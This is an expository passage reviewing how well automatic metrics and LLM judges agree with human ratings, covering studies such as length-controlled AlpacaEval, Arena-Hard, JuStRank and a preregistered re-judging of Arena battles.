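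For each prompt, each metric and each human criterion, such as readability or faithfulness to the content, gave a ranking of the systems. The distance between two rankings is the share of system pairs that they put in opposite orders. A distance of 0 means the same order, 0.5 means no relation, and 1 means the reverse order.

| Comparison | Average distance | Equivalent Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
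| Two human criteria | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Two metrics | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A metric and a human criterion | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The metrics agreed with one another much more than with human ratings, even when they were published almost two decades apart. Colombo and colleagues then trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics. On held-out data, the correlation between its predictions and the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Predicting ratings on one criterion from human ratings on the others worked considerably better, and adding the metrics hardly helped.

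Colombo and colleagues suggest that human ratings on different criteria are similar because good systems tend to be good in every respect. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because when one person rates a summary for both readability and content, a good impression of one may also raise the rating for the other. The metrics may resemble one another because they all compare a response with a reference, so an unusual reference distorts all their scores.

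Evaluators often report several metrics, hoping that agreement between them makes a conclusion more reliable. If the metrics make the same errors, five that score the same system higher may provide little more evidence than one. Colombo and colleagues recommend that developers of new metrics aim for low similarity to existing metrics as well as high agreement with human ratings.

The study excluded metrics based on GPT-3 and GPT-4 because of their cost and undisclosed training data, so its result doesn't cover today's LLM judges. In the later 2025 WMT data, chrF and several LLM judges that don't use references responded in opposite ways to poor reference translations. Their errors must differ, so combining the two types could be more informative than combining BLEU with ROUGE.

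Judges may still resemble each other. In Sun and colleagues' study of data analysis, all three judges gave less weight than voters did to the number of figures in a report. Three judges that agree could therefore share a bias, just as BLEU and ROUGE share a reference. Repeating the distance calculation with current judges would show how much of the ceiling remains. The WMT results can't show this because they report each metric's agreement with people, not with other metrics.

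### The best metric depends on the task

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how well LLM judges and conventional metrics correlated with human scores of model responses on three software engineering tasks. For translating code between programming languages, the best judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. For writing code from a description, the best judge was only slightly ahead of chrF++, at 0.69 compared with 0.65. For summarizing code in ordinary language, conventional metrics agreed with people better than the judges did.

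This may be because good responses resemble the reference more in some tasks than in others. Two correct programs can have little text in common because they use different variable names and structure, which gives a large advantage to a judge that can follow the logic. Good one-sentence summaries of the same function probably share more words. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who had tested metrics only on code translation would have chosen the wrong kind for summaries.

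*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compares metrics with expert ratings on three sets of medical questions in English and Chinese, most with several reference answers from medical professionals. Judges based on models such as GPT-4 and Gemini correlated with the ratings considerably better than BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did. Extra references should help the overlap metrics most, since a response needs to resemble only one of them, so a shortage of references does not fully explain the judges' advantage.

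*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 data sets with human labels. Agreement varied widely between models and between data sets. It depended on the property being judged, whether the raters were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text. An average over all 20 data sets would have hidden this variation. Current models would probably do better on most of the data sets than the older ones tested, but the software engineering results show that agreement still varies between tasks.

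### When the systems change

All these comparisons are fair to the metrics in one respect, because every metric scores the same responses. However, the ranking of metrics is specific to those responses and can change when newer systems replace the ones that people rated.

A metric that agrees best with human ratings in one comparison can fall behind others in a later one. In Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues' data from 2021, COMET picked the better of two systems more often than any other metric, leading BLEU by almost nine percentage points. At WMT in 2025, its successor COMET-22 picked the same system as people in 70.1% of pairs, while BLEU did so in 76.7%.

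The two studies differ in languages, text length and COMET version, so newer systems account for only part of the reversal. But part of it does result from COMET's success, because once a metric is known to agree with people, developers start training their systems to raise its score. The agreement measured on earlier systems then no longer holds for the newly trained ones. Lavie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to evaluate versions of a system with any metric used in training it.

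## Experiments on automatic leaderboards that imitate the Arena ranking

WMT's organizers have people rate the same translations that the metrics score. Developers of chatbot benchmarks often use a cheaper standard, Arena's published ranking. They have a judge model rank systems on a fixed set of prompts and calculate how closely the result matches Arena's ranking, so nobody needs to vote on the benchmark's own prompts. In 2024, developers advertised benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard by their high correlation with Arena. The benchmarks seemed to predict a system's Arena rank for $10 or $20.

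### AlpacaEval and long responses

AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference system and the judge. The judge receives the two systems' responses to each instruction in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated system's response is better. The system's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

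AlpacaEval's judge favoured long responses. The developers did not correct for this at first because people showed a similar preference in their data, but the bias became easy to exploit on a public leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. On the leaderboard of March 2024, a small Mistral model that wrote 16 responses and submitted the best one had a win rate of 34.9%, against 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus. The Mistral model's responses were nearly twice as long.

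To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated system m, the reference system b and an instruction x, it gives the probability that the judge prefers m as

P = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The first two terms, θ_m and θ_b, are overall strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how much length affects the verdicts on this system. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long response even longer changes little. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference system, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect systems differently.

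The program estimates γ_x once from all systems together, then fits the remaining terms for each system separately. Adding a new system therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged. The length-controlled win rate is what the regression predicts when both responses have the same length, which makes the length term zero:

win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

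Suppose θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ_m = 1, the difficulty term is zero, and the system's response is one standard deviation longer than the reference system's. The regression predicts that the system has a 57% chance of winning, compared with 38% without the length term.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for concise or detailed responses. Claude 3 Opus's win rate rose to 40.4%, and the small Mistral model's fell to 30.0%. Across 38 systems, the Spearman correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it may be partly due to chance. The reduced sensitivity to length is stronger evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on Arena's ranking.

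The length correction can be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where they were much better than the reference and about as long. The regression then attributed most of the losses to length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ_m reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a subtler effect in a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits, whose length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

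### Arena-Hard and difficult prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) concentrated on the prompts when they developed Arena-Hard, which they describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. If a prompt is so easy that every system answers it well, the judge's choice between the responses is close to random, so they selected 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 on Arena.

1. They removed duplicates, conversations of several turns and prompts in languages other than English.
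2. A program grouped the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The prompt's score is the number of qualities it has. A greeting scores 0, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores 7.
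4. They dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics with an average below 5.
5. They drew two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

A judge then compares each system's responses with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of responses in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per system.

Li and colleagues also introduced three measures for comparing benchmarks. One of these, separability, is the share of pairs of systems whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. On 20 systems from April 2024, it was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench. A benchmark needs some separability to be useful, but a high value doesn't mean the ranking is right, because a metric that only counted words would also clearly separate wordy systems from terse ones.

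The second measure, confidence agreement, is an average score over pairs of systems. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the two systems and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. MT-Bench scored only 26.6%, although its Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.90, because most of the differences in its ranking were within its margin of error. Arena-Hard scored 90.9%. Under the stated definition, the maximum would be 85.8%, the share of pairs that Arena separates, so Li and colleagues presumably averaged over only those pairs.

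The third measure, the pair rank Brier score, uses the probability, estimated from a benchmark's results, that one system is worse than another. It is the average squared difference between that probability and the Arena result, which is 1 if the first system ranks lower and 0 if it ranks higher. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. Arena-Hard scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.11.

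Arena-Hard's advertised correlation of 98.6% depends on one particular version of the Arena ranking. The table shows Spearman correlations for the same 20 systems.

| Arena ranking used as the standard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English votes | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| English votes on hard prompts | 0.967 | not reported | not reported |
| English votes on hard prompts, adjusted for style | 0.949 | 0.881 | 0.907 |

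The style adjustment adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Arena-Hard reaches a correlation of 0.986 only when both its own scores and the votes are adjusted for style. The choice of judge affects the correlation even more. Arena-Hard's correlation with the ranking from all English votes was 0.95 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

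*WildBench* (2024) also uses difficult requests from real users, taken from recorded conversations, with the final selection reviewed by hand. Many of the tasks have several constraints, whereas factual and surface-level requests are more common in AlpacaEval.

All these correlations describe systems from 2024 or earlier. On an Arena-Hard leaderboard from later that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a win rate of 79.3% against GPT-4-0314. Today's leading systems would probably win nearly every comparison, and a fixed reference is least precise at such high win rates. A second version of Arena-Hard, released in April 2025, has new prompts, judges and reference systems. Anyone using one of the three benchmarks on current systems needs to measure its agreement with the Arena ranking again. Arena's AutoEval, which uses a reward model, is now an alternative.

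### Changing one component at a time

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in their prompts and in the judge's task, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Gao and colleagues varied the components separately, using 18 systems, 12 judges and the prompts of both benchmarks, with Arena's ratings of 30 July 2024 as the standard.

The judges scored one response at a time from 0 to 9, chose the better of two responses, or compared two responses on a five-point scale. For each score, Gao and colleagues averaged the ten possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which allows fractional scores such as 6.83. They had the judge compare every pair of systems in one set of comparisons, and each system only with GPT-4-0314 in another. They ranked the systems from single scores by the mean, the median, the win rate or the Bradley–Terry model, and from comparisons by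 the win rate or the Bradley–Terry model.

The table gives Spearman correlations with Arena on the Arena-Hard prompts. The comparisons cover every pair of systems.

| Judge | Single scores, mean | Binary choice, Bradley–Terry | Five-point scale, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
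| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The two strongest judges did well with every format. Llama 3.1 70B, which costs about a hundredth as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo, matched them only when it made binary choices. Differences of a few hundredths between the top correlations mean little, since a correlation of 0.94 over 18 systems has a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.98. The highest correlation, 0.96, is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of 288 combinations tested on the same systems.

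When the judges made binary choices, all 12 agreed more closely with Arena on Arena-Hard's prompts than on AlpacaEval's. Mixtral's correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.74, and GPT-4o's from 0.88 to 0.94. This supports Li and colleagues' view that Arena-Hard owes its results to its prompts. In Gao and colleagues' results, AlpacaEval's prompts sometimes gave higher correlations, although they write that Arena-Hard's always did. When they turned Llama 3.1 70B's single scores into comparisons, the correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 on Arena-Hard's.

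Arena-Hard's five-point scale usually gave a worse ranking than a binary choice. When every pair of models was compared and the ranking was computed with the Bradley–Terry model, the scale did worse in 20 of the 24 combinations of judge and prompt set. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge on the Arena-Hard prompts. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble following the more complex instructions.

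The way the verdicts are counted may also contribute. Both studies count "significantly better" as six wins, "slightly better" as two, and a tie as one win for each side. Suppose a judge finds P slightly better than Q on 60 prompts and Q significantly better on 40. P wins a binary count by 60 to 40, but Q wins the weighted count by 240 to 120. Arena's votes don't record how much better a response was, so its ranking follows the binary count. Li and colleagues chose the weighted scale because it penalizes large losses more, which helps to distinguish systems, but the extra weight can also move the ranking away from Arena's.

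Averaging single scores is the most common way to rank systems, and it works well for strong judges. Many weaker judges give almost every response the same score, so the systems' averages hardly differ. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's mean scores had a correlation of 0.56 with Arena. When Gao and colleagues instead counted which system had the higher score on each prompt and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the same scores gave a correlation of 0.88. But the same change lowered Mixtral's correlation on the Arena-Hard prompts from 0.67 to 0.27.

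Comparing every pair of systems takes many judgments. When Gao and colleagues limited the total number of judgments, using more prompts with fewer comparisons on each gave better results. For most strong judges, comparing every system only with GPT-4-0314 worked about as well as comparing all pairs. However, agreement with Arena tended to be lower when the reference system was stronger, so the usual practice of using a leading model as the reference may be a mistake.

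### When the systems are close together

A developer usually wants to compare two versions of the same model, or a new model with its nearest rival. High correlations over a wide range of systems don't show that a benchmark can do this, because most pairs in such a range are easy. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated Kendall's tau on only the pairs of systems that satisfy two conditions:

- their Arena ratings differ by no more than a threshold u;
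- the 95% confidence intervals of their ratings don't overlap.

The second condition removes pairs that Arena's voters couldn't separate either. As u is lowered, the remaining systems are increasingly similar. If agreement falls as well, noise in the votes is unlikely to be the main reason.

Agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and format when only pairs of systems with similar ratings were counted. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 0.25 when the pairs were limited to those within about 40 rating points, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose by 12.5 percentage points. A 40-point gap means an expected win rate of about 56%, and was roughly the difference between Qwen 1.5 72B and GPT-4-0314 at the time. The estimates for the smallest gaps are rough because 18 systems form only 153 pairs, and the strictest threshold kept about 5% of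 them.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of how researchers test judges. The usual tests cover systems with very different capabilities, while developers use judges to compare systems that are much more alike. Before using a benchmark to choose between two versions of a model, a developer should therefore check how well it agrees with human votes on pairs of models with a similar gap in capability.

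### Three ways to rank the judges

Choosing a judge for a leaderboard requires a ranking of judges, and Gao and colleagues compared three ways of producing one.

| Method | What the judge evaluates | What its results are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Against Arena | The 18 systems' responses to a benchmark's prompts | Arena's ranking of those systems |
| Item by item | Pairs of responses that people have also judged | The human choice on each pair |
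| Item by item, then combined | The same kind of pairs, with the systems identified | The ranking of systems from those human choices |

The last method fits one Bradley–Terry model to the judge's choices and another to the human choices, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings of systems. It requires a data set with human choices, the full responses and many identified systems. Arena's published data lacked the responses, so the experiment used AlpacaFarm, an earlier collection with 22 systems.

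The ranking of judges from AlpacaFarm's combined results was very similar to the ranking based on Arena, although the prompts and systems were different. The item-by-item ranking of judges on AlpacaFarm differed substantially from both. It used the same prompts, systems and human choices as the combined ranking, so the difference must come from combining the choices. Item-level accuracy counts all errors equally, but errors that balance out between systems hardly affect how the systems are ranked.

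Gao and colleagues also tested the judges on LLMBar, a set of response pairs. Its natural part uses responses from real systems, and its adversarial part uses responses constructed to mislead the judge. Accuracy on the natural part predicted which judges ranked systems well better than accuracy on the adversarial part did. An evaluator who can only test judges item by item should at least use real responses, preferably labeled by system so that the judge's choices can be combined for each system.

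### JuStRank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested more judges on more systems. They took the responses of 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and scored them with 48 judge set-ups, which produced about 1.5 million scores. Eight of the set-ups were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each with four different prompts:

- a score from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
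- a yes-or-no question about whether the response is good, scored by the probability of "yes";
- a comparison with GPT-4-0314's response on a five-point scale.

Gera and colleagues used Arena's ranking from English votes on hard prompts as the standard. They tried four ways of turning scores into a ranking and listed each model with its best combination.

| Judge | Format | Aggregation | Kendall's tau |
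|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | labels | win rate | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | reward model | mean | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | comparison | mean | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 to 100 | mean | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 to 100 | win rate | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | probability of "yes" | mean | 0.78 |

A tau of 0.83 means that about 91% of the pairs of systems are in the same order as on Arena. Small reward models did as well as much larger language models. The table may slightly understate how well the reward models did, because it gives the best of only four combinations for each reward model and the best of 16 for each language model.

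The format mattered nearly as much as the model. Scores from 0 to 100 and verbal labels gave significantly better rankings than the other two formats, although GPT-4o did best with comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that weaker judges did better when they compared responses. The two results may not conflict, because the only comparisons in JuStRank use a five-point scale and a fixed reference, which was also a weak format in the earlier experiments. Neither study supports a general rule about whether judges should compare responses or score them separately.

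Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests judges on individual pairs of responses. Judges that scored higher on RewardBench weren't always better at ranking systems. Some of the difference could have other causes, such as slightly different prompts, or reward models tuned to do well on RewardBench.

### Decisive judges and biased judges

To study the errors, Gera and colleagues calculated how often each judge scored one system above another, excluding ties, and compared this win rate with the human one for 968 pairs of systems. Some judges exaggerated the differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger system in about 80% of battles, Llama 3.1 405B often scored it higher in more than 90%.

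They call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting an S-shaped curve, the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α, which converts the human win rate into the judge's. At α = 1, the two are equal. At α = 2, the curve is

judge's win rate = 3w² − 2w³

where w is the human win rate, so 60% becomes 65% and 80% becomes 90%. A value below 1 means that the judge makes differences look smaller than people do.

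Judges were usually more decisive when they gave explicit scores, especially verbal labels. Gera and colleagues offer two explanations. Arena's voters have different tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%, while a single judge has only one. Judges may also recognize strong systems by superficial features of their responses. The researchers couldn't determine how much each contributes, but the large differences between judges suggest that human disagreement isn't the whole explanation.

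Their second measure is bias toward particular systems. For a judge p and a system a, the bias is

B = average over opponents b of (judge's win rate of a against b − human win rate of a against b)

A decisive judge automatically has a positive bias toward strong systems and a negative bias toward weak ones. To remove this effect, Gera and colleagues replace the human win rate in the bias calculation with the value the judge's fitted curve predicts from it. δ, the standard deviation of the corrected biases over all systems, measures how unevenly the judge treats them.

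Most judges shared some biases. They favoured Athene-70B so strongly that many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. A majority vote wouldn't correct an error that most judges share. Gera and colleagues also found cases where a language model favoured its own responses, but the effect wasn't consistent across formats.

More decisive judges tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and tau. Judges with larger biases ranked them worse, with a correlation of −0.56 between δ and tau. This second correlation partly follows from how bias is measured, because a judge whose win rates differ unevenly from the human ones will usually produce a different ranking. Decisive judges produce larger gaps between systems, so fewer responses are needed to identify the better one. But an evaluator should correct for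 decisiveness before estimating the size of a lead.

### How the comparison affects the reported agreement

A benchmark's reported agreement depends on what its developer compares it with. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues studied this in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), using results from more than 40 benchmarks. On samples of 20 systems, AlpacaEval had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure general quality as a chatbot. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined tests with fixed answers, had a tau of 0.81 with the knowledge test MMLU and 0.36 with Arena.

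The choice of systems has a similar effect. The tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which systems were included. With very small random samples of systems, the standard deviation of tau was nearly 0.25. Agreement was lower among systems next to each other in the ranking than among systems drawn from the whole range, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

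Developers often call agreement high if it exceeds a fixed value such as 0.8, whichever correlation they use. In these data, a tau of 0.70 corresponded on average to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81, so switching from tau to Pearson could raise a benchmark's agreement above 0.8 without any change in its results.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten systems, chosen at random from the full range, and reporting agreement separately for groups of similar systems. They also recommend combining several suitable benchmarks into one reference. Together with their method for judging correlation, these steps reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. An average of several benchmarks is a more stable reference, but it isn't the same as human preference. If most of the benchmarks use GPT-4 as the judge, their average will include GPT-4's biases.

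They pass a benchmark if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. Unlike a fixed pass mark, this threshold adapts to the chosen systems, but it is lenient, since about 84% of benchmarks would pass if the correlations were normally distributed.

Perlitz and colleagues also warn that high agreement doesn't mean two benchmarks measure the same quality. Strong models tend to be good at many things, so a mathematics test and a writing test can rank models similarly. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because a benchmark with too few prompts may rank models differently when repeated.

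### Whether the match extends to new systems

The most serious objection to these benchmarks is that their developers already knew the ranking they were trying to match. A developer can change the prompts, the judge, the scale and the corrections until the correlation is high. The final design may then match the Arena ranking better for the systems it was tuned on than for new ones, just as the best of many metrics tested on one data set usually looks better than it is.

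Li and colleagues select prompts for difficulty without using the Arena ranking. On Arena's own prompts, the filtered set had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for two random sets of 500. They repeated the procedure on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, where 250 filtered prompts reached 0.92 and 250 random prompts reached 0.46. The improvement was similar when Llama 3 70B selected the prompts instead of GPT-4 Turbo.

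These results are good evidence that difficult prompts help and that Arena-Hard's 500 prompts aren't a lucky selection. But the tests used the same 20 systems, or a subset of them, so they don't show whether the results hold for other systems. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't show this either, because all 18 of their systems are among those 20.

JuStRank comes closer to a test on new systems, since more than 40 of its 63 systems weren't among the original 20. When GPT-4o compares each system's answers with GPT-4-0314's, the procedure closely resembles Arena-Hard's, and the tau of 0.82 is only a little below the 0.87 that Li and colleagues reported against the same category of votes. But the judge and the aggregation differ, and the 63 systems include many weak models that are easy to place, so the result is encouraging only for a broad ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*,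 a preregistered test on human battles, the median tau of five judges was 0.67, below the target of 0.8.

A benchmark can also stop working because developers optimize for it. When AlpacaEval scores are controlled for length, the systems that drop the most places are open models further trained on preferences, as one would expect if their developers had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes the extreme case, in which systems are built around the judge and the leaderboard ranks them by how closely they imitate it. Its example is a search engine that defines the relevant documents as its own top 20 results and so gets a perfect score. The post argues that using several judges or hiding the labels doesn't solve the problem.

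Developers have responded by correcting for the features that systems exploit. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With their style adjustment, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression can include other features in the same way. However, it can correct only for features that somebody has identified and measured, and a system trained to score well with the judge may exploit others.

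## Live human votes judged again by language models

A benchmark's ranking may differ from Arena's because of the judge or because Arena's voters saw different prompts. Researchers can rule out the prompts by having language models judge the same battles that people voted on. They can then compare individual verdicts as well as rankings.

### What the 85% on MT-Bench counted

The best-known agreement figure comes from a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had both GPT-4 and human experts, mostly graduate students, compare six models' responses to 80 questions. GPT-4 matched the experts' choices 85% of the time, while two experts matched each other 81% of the time. Researchers have often cited these figures as evidence that a language model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

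Both figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. With ties included, GPT-4 matched 66% of the votes and experts matched each other 63% of the time. Under either rule, GPT-4 agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. But the 85% covers only comparisons where both the expert and GPT-4 had a clear preference, so it is weak evidence about close battles.

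In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias in five later judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on MT-Bench and two other sets of comparisons. The highest agreement was 71.0%, with a kappa of 0.549. These numbers imply a chance agreement of 36%, about what one would expect with three possible outcomes. The 71.0% therefore probably includes ties and should be compared with GPT-4's 66%.

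Having a judge compare responses in both orders doesn't remove every effect of position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by its sensitivity γ, which is how strongly it responds to a difference x in quality, and by a position effect β. The judge picks a given response with probability logistic(γx + β) if that response comes first and logistic(γx − β) if it comes second.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. If one response is better by 0.5, a judge with the same sensitivity but no position bias would pick it 62% of the time. The biased judge picks it 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, an average of 55%. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, averaging over both orders leaves 1 − D² of the judge's sensitivity, where D is how often the judge picks the first of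 two equally good responses minus how often it picks the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so only 36% of the sensitivity remains.

Ignoring position bias in a single judge makes gaps between systems look smaller but doesn't favour any system. It can change a ranking when an evaluator combines several judges and gives more weight to the more sensitive ones, because a judge with a strong position bias will seem insensitive. On MT-Bench, a combined ranking that ignored position put Claude v1 first. When Liu and colleagues added a position term, GPT-4 came first, as it did in the human votes.

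### Five judges on 4,000 Arena battles

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, published in November 2026, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim had five judges decide 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis code before requesting the verdicts.

The battles come from a public release of 135,634 that Arena collected between April and July 2025. Han and Kim kept conversations with a single prompt, used only the first vote in each, and left out ties and votes for "both bad". They then picked the systems with the most battles, which gave 33 pairs with 111 to 183 battles each. They used 1,000 of these battles to test their procedure and the other 4,000 for the results. Just over half of the 4,000 were in English.

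Each judge saw every battle in both orders and could answer A, B or tie. A system won only if the judge picked it both times, and every other result counted as a tie.

Earlier experiments on automatic leaderboards had suggested that judges can disagree with many individual votes and still rank systems well. Based on this, Han and Kim hypothesized that the judges' median kappa would be below 0.6 and their median Kendall's tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.72, so the hypothesis failed.

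| Judge | Kappa | Votes matched, without the judge's ties | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | about 70% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | about 69% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | about 64% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | about 63% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | about 54% | 0.167 | 15 of 36 |

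The kappas make the judges look worse than they are, because Han and Kim removed the voters' ties, so every tie by a judge counts as a mismatch. The judges tied on 12% to 22% of battles. The third column is an estimate that leaves out those ties and assumes that voters and judges each chose left and right about equally often.

Flash-Lite and Haiku, both low-cost models, agreed with voters more than the larger Claude models did. Larger models' judgments may depend more on correctness and less on presentation than voters' do, but Han and Kim didn't test this. GPT-6 Luna, also a low-cost model, agreed with voters least. It ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering, so its low agreement may be due to that setting as much as to the model. Combining all five judges by majority vote gave a tau of 0.778, below that of the best single judges.

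Han and Kim made two changes after registration, when they had already seen the results of the three Claude judges. They dropped a planned sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they hadn't opened an account with a company that hosts it. They also changed how the majority vote handles ties and missing verdicts. The majority-vote rule doesn't affect any hypothesis, but a sixth judge could have changed the median tau. Even without Luna, the weakest judge, the median is 0.778, below 0.8.

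### Repeating a comparison with a second judge

Evaluators without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check on the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a statistically significant preference, using one low-cost judge from each of three companies. They counted one judge's result for a pair as conclusive if its preference was significant, and two judges' joint result as conclusive if both significantly preferred the same system.

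| Judges | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, a significant improvement that supported the preregistered hypothesis. The entire improvement came from removing Luna's errors. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because both got the same pair wrong. Any combination that included Luna reached a conclusion on only about a third of the pairs.

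Frequent disagreement between two judges therefore suggests that at least one is unreliable, but it doesn't show which. Even when the judges agree, both may still differ from the voters.

### How many verdicts a judge needs

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for each pair of systems. They looked for the smallest sample size that gave the voters' overall preference at least 95% of the time. The table covers the 23 pairs where voters preferred one system in at least 60% of battles.

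| Source | 25 battles | 50 battles | 100 battles | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

On most pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough, but eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Each of these judges has one set of preferences, so when it prefers the same system as voters, its verdicts are less noisy than their votes.

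With Opus as the judge, none of the sample sizes tested was large enough for 8 of the 23 pairs. Its verdicts on those pairs either favoured the wrong system, which more verdicts can't correct, or were close to even. Han and Kim conclude that collecting a small set of human votes to find out which judge suits the task helps more than collecting extra verdicts. Judging fees for the whole study were only about $157.

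### When several judges disagree with the voter

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 battles. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

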